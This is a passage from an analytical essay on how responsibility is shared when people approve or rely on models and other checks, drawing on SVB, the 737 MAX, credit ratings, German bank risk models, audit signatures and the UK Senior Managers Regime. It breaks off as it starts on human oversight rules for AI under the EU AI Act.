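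This is weak evidence about blame in general. Elish quotes a few headlines and stories for each accident but does not describe a systematic sample of the coverage, so we can't tell what share of it blamed the operators. Both accidents were already textbook examples of how complex systems fail. She accepts that the operators' actions made matters worse, so the newspapers had some basis for blaming them. She also limits her claim to cultural perceptions, mainly American ones, and leaves legal liability aside. The two cases do show that the public can blame the operator even when official investigators describe a much wider failure.

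Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. Elish points out that the overdoses came to light slowly, after months of inquiries had already assigned fault to the manufacturer, and that the technicians could not see that anything had gone wrong. Her account implies, roughly, that crumple zones form soon after a highly publicised accident in which an operator was visibly struggling with the machine.

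She opens with a car accident from March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise the victim as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) reported that prosecutors had cleared Uber of criminal liability. In 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She bore some blame because she had been looking down just before the impact, but Uber had decided whether the car could brake without her.

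### Ratings written into the rules

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA at the top. Before 2008, rating agencies used models to grade securities built from thousands of home loans, and the firms that sold the securities paid for the grades.

US regulators had spent decades writing the ratings of recognised agencies into their rules. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations explained in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that banks, insurers, pension funds and money market funds all faced restrictions that depended on whether a security was "investment grade", meaning above a certain rating. Ratings also determined how much capital a bank needed. Under a 2001 rule, a bank had to hold about $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans it kept, but only about $1.60 for every $100 of AAA-rated mortgage securities. A top rating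 was therefore worth money to a bank even if it was inaccurate. The subcommittee found that the investment-grade limits encouraged investment banks and investors to seek top ratings, and the agencies to provide them.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, concluded in January 2011 that investors had relied on credit ratings, "often blindly", and that "in some cases, they were obligated to use them" (quoted by the finance blog Calculated Risk, 2011). It found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Risk.net's *Iosco blames widespread credulity for credit crisis* reports that IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, had already complained that too many investors used ratings as their "sole method of assessing risk". Regulators made the same mistake. Brookings' *Credit Rating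 Agencies in the Crosshairs* reports that Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, told the inquiry that many regulators, including her own agency, had assumed AAA securities would stay easy to sell.

Four of the commission's ten members dissented from its report, and a House committee split over it along party lines, according to Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*. But in a bipartisan study, the Senate subcommittee also faulted the agencies, calling inaccurate AAA ratings "a key cause" of the crisis, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*.

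Relying blindly on a rating and being required to use one are very different when assigning blame. A pension fund that could buy only investment-grade securities had to check the rating, but it did not have to buy everything that passed, and it was free to read the loan documents too. Many buyers seem to have treated this minimum requirement as sufficient. A bank calculating its required capital had less choice, because it had to use the rating even if its staff distrusted it.

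Buyers differed greatly in how much they could have found out. A town treasurer with a few million dollars to invest could not have analysed thousands of mortgages, and had about as good an excuse as the loan officer who trusted the validator. Large banks that assembled such securities themselves had no such excuse. A few investors read the loan documents before the crash and bet against the securities, so some of the weaknesses could be found. AAA mortgage securities also often paid more interest than AAA company bonds, and a professional might have asked whether the extra interest reflected extra risk.

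The agencies did not accept responsibility for the decisions either. The Senate subcommittee quoted one agency's small print, which told users that they "should not rely on any credit rating" in making an investment decision. Regulators required institutions to use ratings, the agency that issued them told users not to rely on them, and buyers said they had met the regulators' requirement. This is the clearest diffusion of responsibility in these cases. It is harder to say how much the rules contributed, because the subcommittee also attributed the reliance to the complexity of the securities, which would have tempted buyers to trust a rating even without regulation. Many investors outside the US rules trusted the ratings too.

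The punishment fell on companies. Standard & Poor's paid about $1.4 billion in 2015 to settle government claims over its ratings, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017. Investors who had trusted the ratings paid mostly through their losses.

Congress withdrew the official endorsement in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which told federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their regulations with their own standards of creditworthiness. Since 2013 a national bank has had to decide for itself whether a bond's issuer can be expected to repay it, though it may still consult a rating. This is an unusually clear change in role-responsibility, because the duty to judge moved from the rating agency back to the buyer. It is less clear whether buyers now check more carefully. Many private investment mandates still refer to ratings, and a bank can meet the new standard with brief documentation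 that relies heavily on one.

### How Silicon Valley Bank dealt with a limit

Silicon Valley Bank mostly served technology companies. The Federal Reserve reported that the bank's assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rise, such bonds lose value and depositors may leave for better rates elsewhere.

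The bank measured this danger with a model of the economic value of equity, which is the present value of what a bank owns minus the present value of what it owes. The result depends heavily on how long the bank expects depositors to stay. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of bonds and owes depositors $92 billion, so its equity is $8 billion. Rates then rise by one percentage point. Duration, measured in years, gives the approximate percentage change in value, so bonds with a duration of four years lose about 4 per cent, or $4 billion. The deposits offset part of the loss, because the bank can keep paying depositors the old low rate until they leave. If the bank assumes that deposits have a duration of two years, they offset about $1.8 billion and equity falls by 27 per cent. If it assumes three and a half years, they offset about $3.2 billion and equity falls by 10 per cent. If the bank's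 limit is a 15 per cent fall, it can therefore end a breach by changing this one assumption while owning the same bonds.

Silicon Valley Bank did much the same. It had breached its long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 managers lengthened the assumed duration of deposits, citing a consultant's study and their own analysis. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of the review it published in April 2023, called the change "poorly supported", because the bank had little historical data, its deposits were recent and its customers were unusual. The new assumption made the risk look smaller, but "no risk had been taken off the balance sheet". From March to July the bank also removed hedges that protected it against rising rates. As rates kept rising, the model soon showed a breach again. When the bank repeatedly failed its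 own test of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, managers looked for more funding but also switched to less conservative assumptions.

The model had produced roughly the right warning for years, and these managers overruled it and then altered it, so automation bias does not explain their decisions. Nor can they say they trusted a competent review, because there was hardly any review. According to the Federal Reserve, the bank did not backtest its interest-rate model, and its financial risk group worked alongside the business more than it challenged it. Internal auditors had reported problems since December 2020 but lacked the standing to get them fixed.

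The directors' position is more mixed. The Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew about the breaches, although the board's risk committee did. The board's statement of how much risk the bank would accept covered short-term income but left out the long-term measure, so the directors outside the committee were ignorant partly because of what the board had chosen to look at. They could also have noticed, without any technical knowledge, that the bank had tripled in size and needed to ask different questions.

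Supervisors saw many of the problems but did little about them. In January 2022 the bank told them it was considering lengthening its deposit assumption, which did not match its experience, and they recorded no concern. Examiners had noticed breached limits in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but raised the weaknesses only as advice or spoken observations. A single examiner covered interest-rate risk, and sometimes liquidity and model risk too, in two or three weeks. In November 2022 supervisors issued a formal finding that the bank's simulations were unreliable, because income had fallen when the model predicted it would rise. They planned to lower the bank's rating for interest-rate risk, but had not finished doing so when it failed on 10 March 2023, the day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion.

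The 2021 change of supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank fits the experiments on second checkers better than anything at JPMorgan does. A larger, more experienced team took over and soon found basic weaknesses, but the previous team had just rated the bank satisfactory. The Federal Reserve found that this rating "set the default view" and made downgrades harder. Staff questioned whether it would be reasonable to issue a different rating so soon. The new team still saw the problems, but because of the earlier rating they felt they needed more evidence before acting.

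### Whose approval protected whom at Silicon Valley Bank

More than three years after the failure, a federal court considered whether the managers could use other people's approval as a defence. The bank's former parent company wanted $1.71 billion in deposits back from the FDIC. Judge Beth Labson Freeman rejected the claim on 28 August 2026, ruling that the parent was responsible for its officers' mismanagement (Stempel, 2026, *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*). The officers had bought another $32.7 billion of long-term bonds in 2021 while the bank was breaching its limits.

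Legge's *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust's $1.71B Deposit* describes several explanations the officers gave. They said they doubted the model's accuracy, an excuse Freeman called "unfounded". They also said they had followed outside advisers, but she found that they had repeatedly acted against the advice and had hired the advisers to lend "legitimacy" to their decisions. The parent argued that the directors had approved the officers' actions. Freeman replied that officers are not protected merely because directors took part in a decision, and that in any case the directors had never authorised them to depart from the bank's limits.

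Under California law, the business judgment rule shields directors from liability for many honest mistakes, but the court applied an ordinary negligence standard to the officers, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026). So the law can be gentler to the people who approve a decision than to those who propose it and carry it out. This is a reason to doubt that approving a decision always attracts legal blame, but it is also some evidence that another person's approval does not remove the blame from those who proposed the decision and carried it out.

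Freeman's ruling settled a dispute over money, and the officers were not the ones being sued. Another judge ruled that 17 former executives and directors must face a separate FDIC lawsuit, which continues (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure*, 2025). Investors are suing KPMG, which audited the bank's parent, and a court let their claim go ahead in August 2026 (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion to Amend the Complaint*, 2026). Senators complained in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the Federal Reserve had still not held any of the executives accountable.

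### A maker that certified part of its own aircraft

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed minutes after take-off. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, a false reading from a single sensor set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017. US law allows the FAA to delegate some of this work to a manufacturer's employees, who act for the agency while the company pays them. There are sensible reasons to delegate, since Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any regulator could, and commercial flying became much safer over the decades in which the FAA did so. But Boeing changed MCAS during development so that it worked at low speeds and could move the tail surface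 about four times as far, and the FAA did not receive full information about the change. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in October 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it.

Boeing's safety case also relied on the assumption that a crew would recognise and counter a false activation within about four seconds. In its final report in September 2020, the House Transportation Committee described a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found that they had not told the agency. As with the autopilots that Elish described, the certification made a slow crew appear to be at fault.

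The Lion Air pilots had no information about MCAS because Boeing had left it out of their manual, so their excuse is as complete as the loan officer's. The Ethiopian crew knew more, since Boeing and the FAA had by then told pilots to use an existing procedure for a runaway tail trim. They began the procedure but could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air at that speed. They switched the trim motor's power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They had also left the engines at high thrust. American and French investigators later criticised Ethiopia's official report for including too little about the crew's performance.

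Early blame fell largely on the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, as Elish would expect. After the first crash, Boeing pointed to the airline's maintenance and to another crew that had coped with the same fault the day before. After the second, its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that in some cases pilots had not completely followed the procedures, and a senior member of Congress suggested that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. But by the end of 2019, regulators had grounded the aircraft worldwide, Indonesian investigators had listed its design and certification among the causes, and Boeing had dismissed Muilenburg. The second crash probably did more than any inquiry to change people's minds, because two crews at different airlines had lost control in the same way within five months. If there had been only one crash, people might have blamed the pilots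 for much longer.

The FAA had less excuse than the pilots. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and no FAA official faced charges.

Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot. His job included dealing with the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. In 2016 he wrote to a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator and that he had therefore unknowingly misled regulators. He later asked the FAA to keep MCAS out of the manual. Prosecutors said he had concealed the change to MCAS to spare Boeing the cost of extra training. His lawyers said that engineers had never told him the full story and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas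 jury deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted him of the remaining charges.

Forkner's acquittal means only that the prosecution did not prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt. He had some control over what the FAA and pilots learned, so he was not a pure crumple zone. But he did not design MCAS or choose to let it depend on one sensor. Nor did he create the commercial pressure, which was considerable because Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. In a 2021 settlement worth $2.5 billion, the Justice Department attributed the deception to two technical pilots and stated that senior management had not facilitated it. It later accused Boeing of breaking the terms but chose not to prosecute, and a judge dismissed the charge against the company in November 2025. Forkner worked in the middle of the company, and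 prosecutors charged nobody above him.

### What failures leave out

Investigators examine approvals that went wrong. Suppose banks submit 1,000 models for review and 50 have a serious flaw. Five models fail if reviewers catch 45 of these, and 50 fail if they catch none. In both cases, reviewers had approved every model that failed. Readers of failure reports are most likely to remember that fact, but it cannot be used to judge whether review works.

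The evidence also leaves out survivors. In 2022 the Federal Reserve listed the banks with the highest unrealised losses relative to capital. Some smaller banks ranked above Silicon Valley Bank, and only five US banks failed in 2023. Some survivors may have had equally weak models and directors who asked as few questions. Nobody has published a comparably detailed review of them, so it is easy to mistake common habits for the causes of a collapse.

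Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledged that it had written its review "with the benefit of hindsight" and in less than seven weeks. Silicon Valley Bank had breached its limits on and off for five years without failing, and if interest rates had fallen in 2022, people might have praised its managers for removing the hedges. The best protection against hindsight is to judge people by standards they had accepted beforehand. According to Law360's *Ex-SVB Exec Concedes 'Excessive Risks' As FDIC Trial Opens*, the bank's former finance chief conceded in court that it had taken "excessive risks" under its own definition. Those risks would count against the managers even if the bank had survived.

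Investigators may have something at stake too. In 2023 the Federal Reserve blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers first, then its own supervisors, and then a loosening of the rules in 2019. In 2026 it commissioned a second review from an outside firm, partly because its own staff had done the first one on an "expedited timeframe". Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, has since said that supervisors knew the bank's main weaknesses at least nine months ahead and failed to act appropriately, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*. In a June 2026 letter, senators had already questioned the firm's links to the official who designed the 2019 changes, which Bowman had voted for. Her account is compatible with the 2023 review, since supervisors can be slow to act under strict or loose rules. But anyone who measured blame by counting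 how often a report mentions each party would get different results from different reports.

We also cannot tell from these cases how common any pattern is. If the Boeing pilots count as a crumple zone and the other two failures produced none, the share is one in three. Even if the three were a random sample of failures, which they are not, that result would be statistically compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. A useful estimate would have to start from a list of approvals, including the many that nobody had reason to investigate.

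## Field studies of approved models and named signatories

Banks in Germany report every business loan of at least €1.5 million to the central bank, including the chance of default that their own models predict. The central bank's records also show which borrowers later defaulted, so economists can study approved models in ordinary use, most of which never featured in an inquiry. Other researchers have studied whether people take more care when a law requires a named person to sign for the work.

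### German loans under approved and waiting models

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses these records for 2008 to 2012. From 2007, German banks could ask their supervisor for permission to calculate the capital they needed with their own models of default, and 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data did so. The supervisor examined the models one portfolio at a time and delayed approval until it was satisfied. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans under approved models and others under models awaiting approval. The bank estimated the chance of default for both groups of loans, but a lower estimate reduced the capital it needed only for loans under approved models.

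| | Loans under approved models | Loans whose models were waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance of default within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, depending on the year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average initial loss, as a share of the loan | 0.51% | 0.49% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The approved models predicted too few defaults in all five years. At the same banks, the models awaiting approval predicted about the right number in 2008 and slightly too many after that. Yet the approved models were somewhat better at telling which borrowers would default. They ranked borrowers in roughly the right order of risk but underestimated the risk for all of them.

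Firms in the approved portfolios might have differed from the others in some way that misled the models. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that borrowed in the same year from two of these banks, one with an approved model and one still waiting for approval. The bank with the approved model estimated the firm's chance of defaulting within a year to be 22 to 29 per cent lower than the other bank did. If the waiting bank's estimate was 1 per cent, for example, the other bank's would be between 0.71 and 0.78 per cent.

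The banks most likely underestimated risk to reduce the capital they had to hold. Capital requirements rise most steeply with estimated risk among the safest borrowers, so a bank saves the most by underestimating the risk of those borrowers, and those estimates were the least accurate. For the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the models predicted that 0.06 per cent of borrowers would default, but 0.53 per cent did. Banks with less capital also gave lower risk estimates for the same firm in the same year. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed about €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76 per cent.

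This design cannot separate the effect of approval from the effect of the reward that came with it, because a model began to save the bank capital as soon as the supervisor approved it. The study is good evidence that approval and yearly validation did not stop estimates from drifting in the banks' favour, but it does little to show that approval itself made anyone careless.

The way the bias arose affects who is to blame for it. Banks could not alter an approved model without permission, and their estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when those loans moved to an approved model. The bias was mainly in estimates for new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues think banks may have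 left out unfavourable judgements that a supervisor can hardly check, such as doubts about a firm's managers. If so, staff were putting more favourable information into a formula that validators and supervisors had approved. Some of the responsibility would then lie with the people who entered the judgements, and more with any manager who rewarded them for optimism.

### Whether the lenders knew

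Behn and colleagues use interest rates to argue that banks knew about the risk they were not reporting. On average, banks charged 0.9 percentage points more on loans under approved models, although they reported a lower chance of default for those loans.

The interest rates are limited evidence. The central bank did not collect them, so the researchers worked them out from repayments and firms' accounts, which they could do for only 11,759 yearly observations. The difference in rates also held when the same firm borrowed from different banks in the same year, but the firm's chance of default is the same at each bank, so the higher rate must have had another cause, such as a longer loan. However, the bank reporting the lower risk did not charge a lower rate, which does support the argument.

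Even if a bank priced the risk correctly, its signatories may not have known about it. One set of employees agrees rates with customers and another estimates defaults for the supervisor, and perhaps nobody compared the rates with the estimates. Some of the bias could also arise innocently. If several banks compete to lend to a firm, the bank whose model gives the lowest estimate of the firm's risk is the most likely to win, so the loans a bank makes will tend to be those whose risk its model underestimates.

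Validators could notice the problem without looking at interest rates, because banks had to validate approved models every year and adjust them if defaults did not match predictions. Suppose a validator checks 1,000 loans, about as many as the average bank in the study had under approved models. The model predicts 18 defaults and there are 25. Chance alone would produce 25 or more about 7 per cent of the time, so a validator could reasonably let this pass after one year. After five such years there would be 125 defaults against a predicted 90, which would almost never happen by chance if defaults were independent. Recessions do make many firms fail together, but the models still awaiting approval went through the same recession without the same error. By 2012, validators with records like these could hardly say that they had too little evidence.

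The supervisors had a better excuse, because they were examining hundreds of models one at a time and could not see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues leave open whether the supervisors were naive or too close to the banks.

### Lower estimates from banks short of capital

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared what 15 large banks reported about the same loans at the same time, between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower chances of default, by up to one percentage point, which is enough to change the capital needed for a typical loan by about a third.

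The borrower cannot explain this difference, because it is the same for every bank in the loan. A cautious bank might both hold more capital and make more pessimistic estimates, so Plosser and Santos also compared each bank with itself over time, and the link between capital and estimates remained. It was concentrated among borrowers without publicly traded shares, where banks have more room for judgement. Some of the banks were still waiting for approval, so the result does not come only from approved models.

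Trading losses provide a quicker test, since they arrive within days. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations of large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. These banks reported value-at-risk at the 99 per cent level, so their losses should have exceeded it on one trading day in 100, or 0.63 times a quarter, however risky their positions were. The average was close to that, at 0.54, but it was 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 during it, so the models overstated risk in calm markets and greatly understated it during the crisis. When a bank's equity capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, its losses exceeded value-at-risk 1.17 more times during that quarter.

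Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules to test whether some banks just had poor models that failed at the same time as their capital fell. A bank whose losses exceed value-at-risk up to four times in a year avoids extra scrutiny, but a fifth time brings scrutiny and usually a higher capital requirement. A bank therefore has more to lose from its fifth excess loss than from its sixth. Banks just above the threshold went on to have almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as banks just below it, so the check seems to have restrained banks mainly until they failed it. Model quality is unlikely to differ so sharply between banks with four excess losses and banks with five, although a bank with five has by definition had a slightly worse year.

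Validators can also test a model against the wrong data. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their market-risk models on profits that included fees and commissions, which value-at-risk does not cover. Suppose value-at-risk is $100 million, and on one day the bank loses $105 million on its positions but earns $10 million in fees. The recorded loss is $95 million, so the model passes that day's test. If an executive had asked whether anyone had backtested such a model, as Ina Drew could have done at JPMorgan, the answer would have been yes, which is true but misleading.

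### What validators report about their own standing

Validators may notice problems like these but be unable to get anyone to act. The evidence for this is self-reported, and validators, whose job is to find flaws, probably tend to think others should pay more attention to what they find.

ProSight's *The Model Risk Questions Senior Leaders Should Be Asking* summarises a survey of banks conducted before the US agencies replaced their guidance in April 2026. More than half of respondents said their bank understood very or extremely well why model risk staff need independence, but a large minority did not. Respondents at banks of all sizes said they had too few staff. Their answers about vendors are more worrying. Eighty-eight per cent said their bank outsourced some part of developing, validating or running models, and only 2 per cent thought vendors did very or extremely well at describing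 the parts of a model that customers cannot see. Yet 96 per cent said their bank had not dropped any vendor over model risk in three years. The banks may have been satisfied with their vendors in other ways, or they may have had no alternative.

Anonymous executives gave a bleaker account in *The loneliness of the model risk manager*, a 2026 opinion article on the trade news site Risk.net. They said validators' warnings rarely led to urgent action unless a regulator stepped in, and that at some banks, managers who disliked a result pressed the model risk team until the result looked more acceptable. Others described banks where senior people took their work seriously, and often named JPMorgan. A few conversations cannot establish how common either experience is. But if banks act on validators' warnings mainly when regulators insist, the weaker US guidance of 2026 will reduce validators' standing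 even at banks that keep the same organisational structure.

### Auditors who sign in their own names

One response is to put a person's name on each approval. Nobody appears to have tested this on models, but several countries have tried it with company audits. An auditor checks other people's work, as a validator does, and gives a formal opinion that others rely on, as a signatory does.

British auditors used to sign reports in the name of their firm. After shareholders raised concerns, *Shareholder involvement*, a proposal from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, recommended naming the partner who signs. The law required the partner in charge to sign personally for financial years beginning in or after April 2008.

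In a 2013 study of the change, Joseph Carcello and Chan Li found signs of better audits. Companies reported smaller abnormal accruals, the parts of profit that neither cash nor normal business explains and that managers can use to make results look better. Fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target, and more received a qualified report, in which the auditor states a reservation. Audit fees also rose, which may have been because partners were doing more work or because they were charging for the greater risk to their reputations. Likewise, partners might have qualified more reports because they looked harder or because they wanted to protect themselves. The improvement in the accounts is therefore the best evidence of greater care.

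The rule took effect during the financial crisis, which also changed company accounts in ways unrelated to the rule. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (2017) accounted for this by comparing British companies with companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands, where partners had already been signing for at least two years. More analysts began to follow the British companies, and analysts' forecasts for them became more accurate. This suggests the accounts became more useful, but it is little evidence of how any partner behaved.

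Research in other countries has been less encouraging. In a 2014 study, Allen Blay and colleagues found no evidence that the Dutch signature rule improved audits. Since 2017, US audit firms have had to disclose the partner's name in a public filing. In a 2019 study, Lauren Cunningham and colleagues compared affected companies with several control groups and found little evidence of a change in audit quality or fees.

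The American rule is a weaker test because it puts the partner's name on a separate form and does not require the partner to sign the report. The form may also have added little, because the colleagues, clients and inspectors best placed to punish a bad audit already knew which partner had run it. Professional pilots in the flight simulator similarly showed no measurable improvement when experimenters made them more accountable. At a bank, a signature is likely to matter most where nobody previously knew who had made the decision, as with a committee whose minutes record only that "the limit was not adopted".

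### Executives who certify the accounts

Senior executives rely on other people's checks far more than an audit partner does. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. It requires the chief executive and finance chief of a company listed in the US to certify that they have reviewed each financial report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison.

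Researchers first looked at share prices. In summer 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found no clear market reaction when the executives did so, while Beverly Hirtle of the New York Fed found that shares in bank holding companies rose slightly. Both results concern what investors believed, and an executive could have sworn to the accounts without checking anything new.

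In a 2008 study of company accounts, Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that after the Act, companies managed their profits less through accounting adjustments and more through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The Act also changed much else, so certification may not be the cause. If it was, it changed how companies managed their profits more than their motive for doing so. The German banks may have done something similar by leaving the approved formula alone and becoming more optimistic about its inputs.

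A signature also does not prove what the signatory knew. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried for false certification under the Act. Five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later a civil court, which required less proof, ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. Many executives now ask the managers below them to sign supporting certificates. This could mean that people closer to the facts do more of the checking, but it also makes it easier for executives to blame those managers.

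Changing the design of the form is unlikely to help much. A 2012 paper reported that people were more honest when they signed at the top of a form than at the bottom. The same researchers later failed to replicate the result, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found evidence of fabricated data.

### Reasonable steps under the UK regime

The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes a named person answerable for a whole area of a bank. In 2013 a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament at first planned to presume senior managers responsible for a breach in their area unless they could show otherwise. It dropped this presumption before the regime began in March 2016, so the regulator has to prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps.

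This standard is demanding, but a manager who did what a competent person in that job would have done has a defence, even if the bank broke the rules. The law here is close to the capacitarian view of ignorance, on which people are to blame for not knowing what they should and could have known.

In a 2020 evaluation, the PRA reported that the great majority of firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because firms were describing their own conduct to their regulator. Even an honest firm could also count better record-keeping as better behaviour.

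### The supplier's letter at TSB

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its accounts to a new computer system over a weekend in April 2018. Branches, telephone lines and online banking had failures, and the bank took until December to resolve the disruption. The system came from SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish owner, which relied on 85 other suppliers. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had run SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB, where he was the senior manager responsible for the bank's dealings with SABIS.

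On 5 April, SABIS sent Abarca a letter saying it expected to be ready. SABIS reported written assurances from three of its four critical suppliers and expected the fourth to follow. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), the letter was partly a statement of good intentions. Some tests were unfinished, and all but one of the assurances came with caveats. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter before the board's decision on 18 April. He told the board that SABIS was prepared and wrote, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board received a 972-page memo but not the letter.

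Each business area at TSB had answered a grid of assurance questions and stored its evidence in a shared data room. The risk department and the internal auditors had given opinions, and outside consultants had written more than 40 reports. But the directors relied on one paragraph from Abarca to judge whether SABIS was ready. Abarca had relied on a letter from SABIS, and SABIS had relied on its suppliers.

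The PRA fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 (15 per cent of his income in the previous tax year) because he settled. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It faulted him for relying on the letter without challenging it enough, and for not having SABIS formally reassessed after repeated problems with services already running on the new system. The PRA wrote that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities".

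The case concerned a computer system, but the same reasoning would apply to a manager who approves a vendor's model. Abarca could reasonably rely on SABIS for technical facts, much as the loan officer at the hypothetical bank relied on the validator. Unlike her, he knew about the incomplete tests and earlier failures, and he could have demanded more evidence. Doing so might not have prevented the disruption, because the direct causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding, and SABIS might have sent another confident letter. Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the findings.

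Abarca had too much control to be a moral crumple zone. But the board had also approved the move, and the regulators announced no fine against any other individual. Slaughter and May, the law firm TSB's board had asked to investigate, criticised the directors in 2019 for not challenging the plans enough. The regime made it easy to identify one person who had fallen short, and that may also have made it easier to stop looking for others. TSB itself paid its two regulators £48.65 million, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. That is about 600 times what Abarca paid.

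### Few penalties and lighter checks

Public penalties under the regime have been rare. In the best-known earlier case, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The fine was for his own actions, so the case revealed little about how far a manager may trust other people's checks. In April 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, had 47 open investigations into senior managers, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. The law firm expected more fines within two years.

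The small number of penalties is hard to interpret. Managers may be taking reasonable steps because they fear the regime, or regulators may struggle to prove that managers are not taking them. Penalty counts also leave out people who resigned or lost a bonus, and managers who asked more questions before signing.

In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed a first set of changes to the regime, aiming to halve the burden on firms. A second set followed on 22 October 2026 and would significantly reduce the number of roles that need enhanced checks, according to the Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026). Firms must currently certify each year that staff below the senior managers who hold certain influential jobs are fit to do them. The regulators want to end this for about 139,000 people, which the FCA thinks could save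 firms £229.9 million a year, as reported in EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026).

These proposals concern checks on whether people are fit for their jobs, not senior managers' duties once in post. A bank could certify fewer staff and still have a chief risk officer who answers for its models. The saving also has to be weighed against a benefit that nobody has measured well.

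The FCA would no longer approve appointments to some senior roles in advance, and firms would only have to notify it of them. Lawyers warn that this could let in unsuitable people, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. They may be right, but approving a manager is a form of mandated review, and if the manager fails, the bank can point out that the regulator approved him. The directors who chose him would lose that excuse if the bank only had to notify the FCA.

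## Human sign-off in the rules for AI

British regulators plan to approve fewer managers in advance, but lawmakers and supervisors elsewhere are writing new rules about the people who approve or oversee AI. The European Union's rules will be legally binding and list what an overseer must be able to do. The US rules for banks are mostly suggestions to examiners.

### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. These include hiring, medicine and credit scoring, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. If the hypothetical bank bought its credit model from a software company, the company would be the provider and the bank the deployer. If the bank built and used its own model,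 it would be both.

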